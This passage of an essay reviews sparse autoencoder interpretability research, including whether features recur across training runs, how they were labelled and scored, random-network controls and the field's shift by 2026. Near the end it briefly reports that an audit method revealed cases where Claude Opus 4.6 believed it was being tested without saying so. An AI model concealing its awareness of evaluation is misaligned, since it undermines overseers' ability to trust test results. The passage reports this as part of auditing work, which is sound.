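In *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, Huben examined the two peaks using six dictionaries that Cunningham had trained on this model. Each dictionary was twice the size of the one before, from 256 to 8,192, and each started from different random weights. The lower peak is at about the value calculated for random directions. In 128 dimensions, the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.088, and one draw in 8,192 exceeds 3.67 standard deviations, or 0.32.

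Huben compared the histogram of the lower peak with histograms from simulated random dictionaries, measuring how much one would have to shift to become the other. The learned features were at most about twice as far from the random sets as the random sets were from each other. A simulation with twice as many candidates was clearly further away, so the test could detect a modest change. By this measure, the features in the lower peak appeared unrelated to anything in the larger dictionary.

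The features in the upper peak matched one larger dictionary and nearly always matched another as well. More than 90% of the features in the 256-entry dictionary recurred, and only seven scored below 0.5. In the 4,096-entry dictionary, under 25% recurred. The number of recurring features rose with dictionary size, but the number of unmatched features rose faster.

The most impressive result is for the smallest dictionary, in which 249 directions had clear partners in a separately trained dictionary, even though the space had only 128 dimensions. This is some of the best early evidence that sparse autoencoders could find more reproducible directions in a real model than it had dimensions.

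Huben suggested that the unmatched features might be dead neurons, attempts to fit noise, or meaningful features that the larger dictionary had missed, but had no evidence to choose between these explanations. Dead neurons would produce a peak like this one, because a unit that never activates contributes nothing to the reconstruction and training stops adjusting its direction.

### What agreement can prove

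In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a much larger test, training autoencoders with 32,768 entries on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They again found two peaks. Two runs shared 42% of their features, counting a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder directions matched with a cosine of at least 0.7. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run.

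Paulo and Belrose objected that MMCS lets many features in one dictionary match the same feature in the other, but their results barely changed when they required one-to-one matches. This is reassuring about the early measurements. *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses MMCS to measure agreement between dictionaries trained from different random initializations.

Agreement between dictionaries also depends on the type of autoencoder. The early posts used a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that separate runs of this type agree with each other more than runs of the newer TopK type do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across 96 TopK runs, about 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%. With a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and about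 as many active features, the shares were 81% and 0.3%, but reconstruction was worse. Some of the agreement found in 2023 may therefore be due more to the training method than to the language model.

More training doesn't remove the disagreement entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for the TopK autoencoders from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never recur fell, then levelled off at about 8%. Undertraining was a problem for the early dictionaries, but probably not the only one.

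An unmatched feature can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately when the feature would activate. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. This supports Huben's suggestion that a dictionary can miss a meaningful feature that another dictionary finds.

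Gerasimov and colleagues propose a different reason for some of the mismatches. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a single plane. The ordinary features recurred in nearly every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe the same plane. In GPT-2, too, the features that failed to recur lay in regions that did recur across runs. Removing these features also damaged the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

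Dictionaries from different training runs can differ even when they closely match the true features. Song and colleagues trained 160-entry dictionaries on data with 80 features. The dictionaries matched the true features at 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because each run filled its spare entries differently. The low percentages that Huben found for large dictionaries therefore do not prove that those dictionaries missed the model's features.

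Trusting a direction because two dictionaries agree on it is the more serious mistake. Two autoencoders that minimize the same loss on the same data can make the same error, such as learning a combined "red circle" direction, and agree perfectly. This undermines the argument that there is only one way to be right, which assumes that errors differ from run to run. Agreement shows that a direction is determined by the data and training method rather than by the starting weights, but not that the language model uses it.

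Agreement between dictionaries is also weak evidence about whether a feature is a basic unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain both new features and features closely related to those in smaller ones, and concluded that the choice of size is subjective. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that two dictionaries with similar directions may still activate different features on the same input.

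Gerasimov and colleagues also trained their TopK autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control similar to one that a reader of the interim report had suggested. The share of stable features fell sharply, so the agreement on the trained model depended on something that model had learned. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well on the random network.

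## Reading and scoring the features

The simplest way to find out what a feature means is to read the text that activates it. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did this for the tiny transformer in their April 2023 slides. For each feature, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly and wrote down what those passages had in common.

### The hand labels of April 2023

Sharkey and colleagues listed labels for a random sample of 31 features. Some labels are very clear. One feature was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another on Greek letters and another on the 9 in years like 1987. One responded to "score" in the sense of upvotes, and a different one to scientific and musical scores. Other features were hard to label. Three have only the label "Polysemantic?". One feature responded to both "parking" and the token "Im", another to equations and fragments of brain-related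 words, and one seemed broken or dead.

*A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* used labels like these to estimate that about 600 features were easy to name. On a plain reading, 17 or 18 of the 31 labels in the slides name a single thing. The feature numbers run up to 984, which suggests a dictionary of 1,024 entries. The same share of 1,024 is about 560 to 600, which is consistent with the estimate, but a sample of 31 leaves a margin of error of about 180 either way.

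A more basic problem is that people are good at finding something in common among a handful of passages. The labels would mean more if someone had labelled neurons or random directions the same way and found fewer clear cases. The slides list that comparison as a next step.

### A dollar sign in Pythia-70M

Riggs's July post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, is about an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons in Pythia-70M. The "600+" is unrelated to the April estimate, which was for a different model. Riggs took a high MCS with a feature in a separately trained dictionary as the sign of a real feature, and read only the top 70, at about two minutes each. Riggs expected that 8,000 to 16,000 features could be learned from the layer.

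Most of the post is a close study of one feature with an MCS of about 0.99. Riggs ran 500,000 tokens through the model and found that the feature was most active in passages of LaTeX, a typesetting language that puts dollar signs around mathematical formulas. The feature was active on the dollar sign that opens a formula but not on the one that closes it.

A feature's top examples can mislead, because a feature that responds strongly to LaTeX might also respond weakly to many other things. So Riggs also sampled passages from each part of the activation range. These were still mostly LaTeX, but one of the weakest activations, 0.14, was on the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff". This suggested that the model was using the surrounding words to distinguish dollar signs in math from dollar signs for money.

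Riggs tested that idea by changing the context. In one passage, the activation on the last dollar sign was 5. Deleting an earlier closing dollar sign lowered it to 3.5, and deleting words like "let" and "where" lowered it too. Adding the word "sold" reduced it sharply. Riggs then put every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, in front of "for all $". Only 97 tokens lowered the activation, and the ones that lowered it most tended to be about money. These tests are much better evidence for the label than a list of top examples, because they could have contradicted it. One test did contradict it. When Riggs ran single tokens through the model with no context, most of the strongest activations did not fit the label, though Riggs thought such inputs might be too unlike normal text to count.

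Riggs next tested whether the feature affects the model's predictions by subtracting the feature's direction, multiplied by its strength, from the activation vector. This seemed to affect only LaTeX-related tokens, making some more likely and others less likely. That is partly because the method subtracts nothing where the feature is inactive, and this feature is rarely active outside LaTeX. Still, the test shows that the direction has some effect on the output, which reading examples cannot show.

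Finally, Riggs checked that the autoencoder had not just copied a neuron that was already monosemantic. Across the ten strongest examples, 60 neurons were always in the top fifth of their own activation range, but only three were always above 0.5. Riggs concluded that the feature involved between 3 and 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred. For contrast, Riggs examined a feature from a failed dictionary in which nearly every feature corresponded to a single neuron. That feature depended on one neuron, and Riggs could not form a hypothesis about its meaning. The comparison covers only one hand-picked feature and one neuron, and Riggs acknowledged that the model also has meaningful monosemantic neurons.

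Two methods failed to show what these features do, although Riggs could say a lot about what activated them. The logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to see which next tokens it promotes, gave nothing meaningful for the dollar-sign feature or for the ten features with the highest MCS. Looking for the tokens whose predictions changed most after removing a feature also produced nonsense.

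Riggs also looked at features with a low MCS. Most were dead or nearly so, with fewer than 10 activations and usually none, which supports one of Huben's guesses about the features that do not recur. The others tended to look more polysemantic, but there were exceptions, such as a feature that affected the model's predictions only for the word right after "rom" (for example "berg" or "eters"). After training more dictionaries on more data, Riggs found further meaningful features with a low MCS, so filtering by MCS discards some good features.

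### More than 3,000 features in the residual stream

Within days Riggs had applied the method to the residual stream and posted *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, which reports more than 3,000 features. Most responded to a single word or a pair of related tokens, such as "not" and "'t", and removing these features changed the model's next-word predictions. Broader features included one that responded to German text, one to the question format of the website Stack Exchange and one to surnames.

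The effects of removing a feature now made sense. Removing a title-case feature, for example, lowered the log-probability of " Of" in a title by 4, making the word about 55 times less likely if the logarithm is natural. The logit lens also worked, showing that the surname feature promoted endings such as "hoff" and "worth". One likely reason is that the model computes its output from the residual stream, whereas an MLP feature first passes through another set of weights.

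The count of 3,000 features is harder to accept, because Riggs said in the comments that the dictionary in the post had only about 2,000 entries, four times the width of the residual stream. Riggs had also trained dictionaries of one, two and eight times the width, and the largest would have had 4,096 entries. Riggs did not say where the figure came from. It must be either the count from the largest dictionary, with about three quarters of its entries counted as features, or a total from several dictionaries, which would probably include many duplicates.

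Readers asked whether the features were more than copies of the input. A model first turns each token into a fixed vector, its embedding, and a feature for a single word could be read straight from that. One reader was impressed by a feature for the pattern "[word] and [word]" because it depends on an earlier token, so the model must have computed it. Another thought the feature might only indicate that the previous token was "and". Riggs replied that removing the word before "and" sometimes had a significant effect too. The Stack Exchange feature depends more clearly on earlier tokens, since it weakened greatly when Riggs removed the "Q" that opens each question.

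Riggs wrote the post quickly and said that comparisons with other methods were still to come. Riggs also reported that replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction had a minimal effect on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. That was too optimistic, at least for the dictionaries in the September paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The same replacement in layer 2 of Pythia-70M's residual stream raised perplexity from 25 to 40, so the dictionary was missing a good part of what the model was using.

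### Letting language models do the reading

In mid-July Cunningham compared sparse autoencoders with other methods, using a procedure OpenAI had published in May for explaining single neurons. Cunningham took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and found the 20 fragments with the highest average activation for a given feature. GPT-4 received five of these, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then received the explanation and ten new fragments, five from the top 20 and five chosen at random, and predicted the activation on every token. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

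GPT-4 explained one feature as the dollar sign in financial data, and this explanation scored 0.38. The feature was also active on "£" and "€", so a broader explanation would probably have scored higher. A low score can therefore result from a bad explanation rather than a meaningless feature.

Cunningham compared the learned features with single neurons, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible. Because the procedure was expensive, Cunningham scored only the first 40 to 150 features from each method. This favoured PCA, whose first 30 or so directions were highly interpretable. Even so, the learned features scored higher than the neurons in the MLP layer, while PCA and ICA did not.

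The autoencoder's features might have had an unfair advantage, because their biases, which are almost always negative, filter out weak activations. Cunningham tested the learned directions without their biases, and on the mixed set of top and random fragments they still scored significantly better than neurons or random directions. Adding similar biases to the random directions did not noticeably improve their scores, so the advantage on this set came from the learned directions. On random fragments alone, however, explanations of the learned directions were almost useless without the biases.

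The MLP dictionary had 2,048 entries for 2,048 neurons, so it could show that the learned directions were easier to explain than the neurons, but not that the layer had more features than neurons. It was the only MLP dictionary that Cunningham had tested.

### The null result in the residual stream

On the main measure, the mixed set of fragments, the learned features in the residual stream scored no higher on average than the stream's individual dimensions, though features with a high MCS did somewhat better. This contradicts the residual stream part of Cunningham's summary, which describes the learned features as superior to every alternative in both the MLP layer and the residual stream.

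Cunningham argued that the mixed measure, which scores top and random fragments together, was misleading here. Suppose a dimension is about 8 throughout passages full of numbers and about 1 elsewhere, varying randomly by about 1 from token to token. Given the explanation "numbers", GPT-3.5 predicts high values in the five top fragments and low values in the five random ones. The correlation over all ten is about 0.96, although the explanation doesn't help predict which tokens within a passage have higher values. Cunningham found several dimensions like this. When Cunningham scored the top and random fragments separately, the learned features did better than every alternative on both.

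The argument's arithmetic is correct, and the separate scores better test whether an explanation works token by token. But Cunningham made the argument after seeing a disappointing result on OpenAI's main measure, and a feature that tracks the topic of a whole passage is still meaningful. A fair summary would have said that the learned features scored better in the MLP layer and that the result in the residual stream depended on the measure.

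In the September paper, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per method in every layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. This time the learned features scored clearly higher than the alternatives on the mixed measure in the early layers, but the lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the learned features had almost no advantage over the alternatives in the last layer. All scores were much lower on random fragments alone, but the learned features were still ahead, especially in the early layers. Limiting PCA and ICA to as many active directions per token as the autoencoder had active features closed only a small part of the gap.

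The individual dimensions of the stream, which had scored so well in July, were now no more interpretable than random directions. The paper does not explain the change. One difference is that the team now set negative values of these dimensions to zero before scoring them.

Scores also vary widely between features, even when the average is high. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Dictionaries smaller than the layer scored about as well as large ones, so the scores are little help in estimating how many features a layer has. In the MLP layers, the team still could not reliably get more working features than neurons. When a dictionary had twice as many entries as the layer had neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the entries were active enough to score.

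### Scores on random networks

An interpretability score that measures what a model has learned should be low for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They used a score that takes less compute than OpenAI's, in which a language model reads an explanation of a feature and some text with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the feature is active on the marked tokens.

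In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores fell to nearly chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. The random networks probably scored well because text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network can preserve that pattern well enough for an autoencoder to find features for individual words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but in the random ones they stayed tied to one or a few.

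This objection applies strongly to some of the early evidence. The features with the highest MCS in Cunningham's July test included one for the word "a" and one for "as" in comparisons, and most of Riggs's residual-stream features were for single words. A good score for such a feature is little evidence that the model learned anything interesting. But the objection is weaker for Pythia-70M than for larger models. Heap and colleagues found that random versions of the small models scored relatively low, and that the gap with trained models narrowed as the models grew. They also used TopK autoencoders, so their results don't apply directly to the 2023 dictionaries. They claim only that average scores can't establish that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

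Riggs's removal tests are more useful here, because a random network makes no sensible predictions for a feature to affect. The September paper reports a further test, using sentences where the model has to work out who receives an object. The team could change the predicted name by editing fewer learned features than PCA directions, which is evidence that at least some learned features matter to the model's computation.

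Reading and scoring the features does not show that they are the units the model uses in its computation. Sharkey, who had introduced the method and supervised the September paper, conceded in the retrospective comment on Conjecture's interim report that sparse autoencoders probably do not learn the features that matter most to the network's function. They find directions that can be separated in the activations, but these need not match the categories the network uses, and Sharkey thought the results were probably too fine-grained.

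### Practical tests and the method's standing in 2026

Later researchers tested whether the features help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple alternatives could match autoencoders on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets.

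Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiment was not a fair test of the decomposition, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better classifier than a probe trained on labelled examples of the exact thing to be detected. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that the team had changed its priorities based on much more than that experiment. He said that several other applications had failed, problems such as missing and absorbed features had emerged, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived.

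Marks is right that performing worse than a probe does not show that the features are false. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that a complete and accurate dictionary would give a large practical advantage. Nanda thought most of the good applications were in discovery, where a researcher does not yet know what to look for. A probe is little help there because it needs labelled examples.

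By December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour. One reason is the growing need for such work, so the change is not simply a judgement on sparse autoencoders.

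One newer method keeps the autoencoder but replaces the list of features with text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions can still be false, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

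Sparse autoencoders remain in use. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a new version that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on such methods.

The neurons may not have needed decomposing at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also says that researchers can now understand most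 neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls the overall argument a working hypothesis. The essay does not overturn Cunningham's finding that learned features scored better than neurons in Pythia-70M. But that comparison gave GPT-4 only five short fragments per neuron, so some low-scoring neurons may have had meanings that a more thorough investigation would find.
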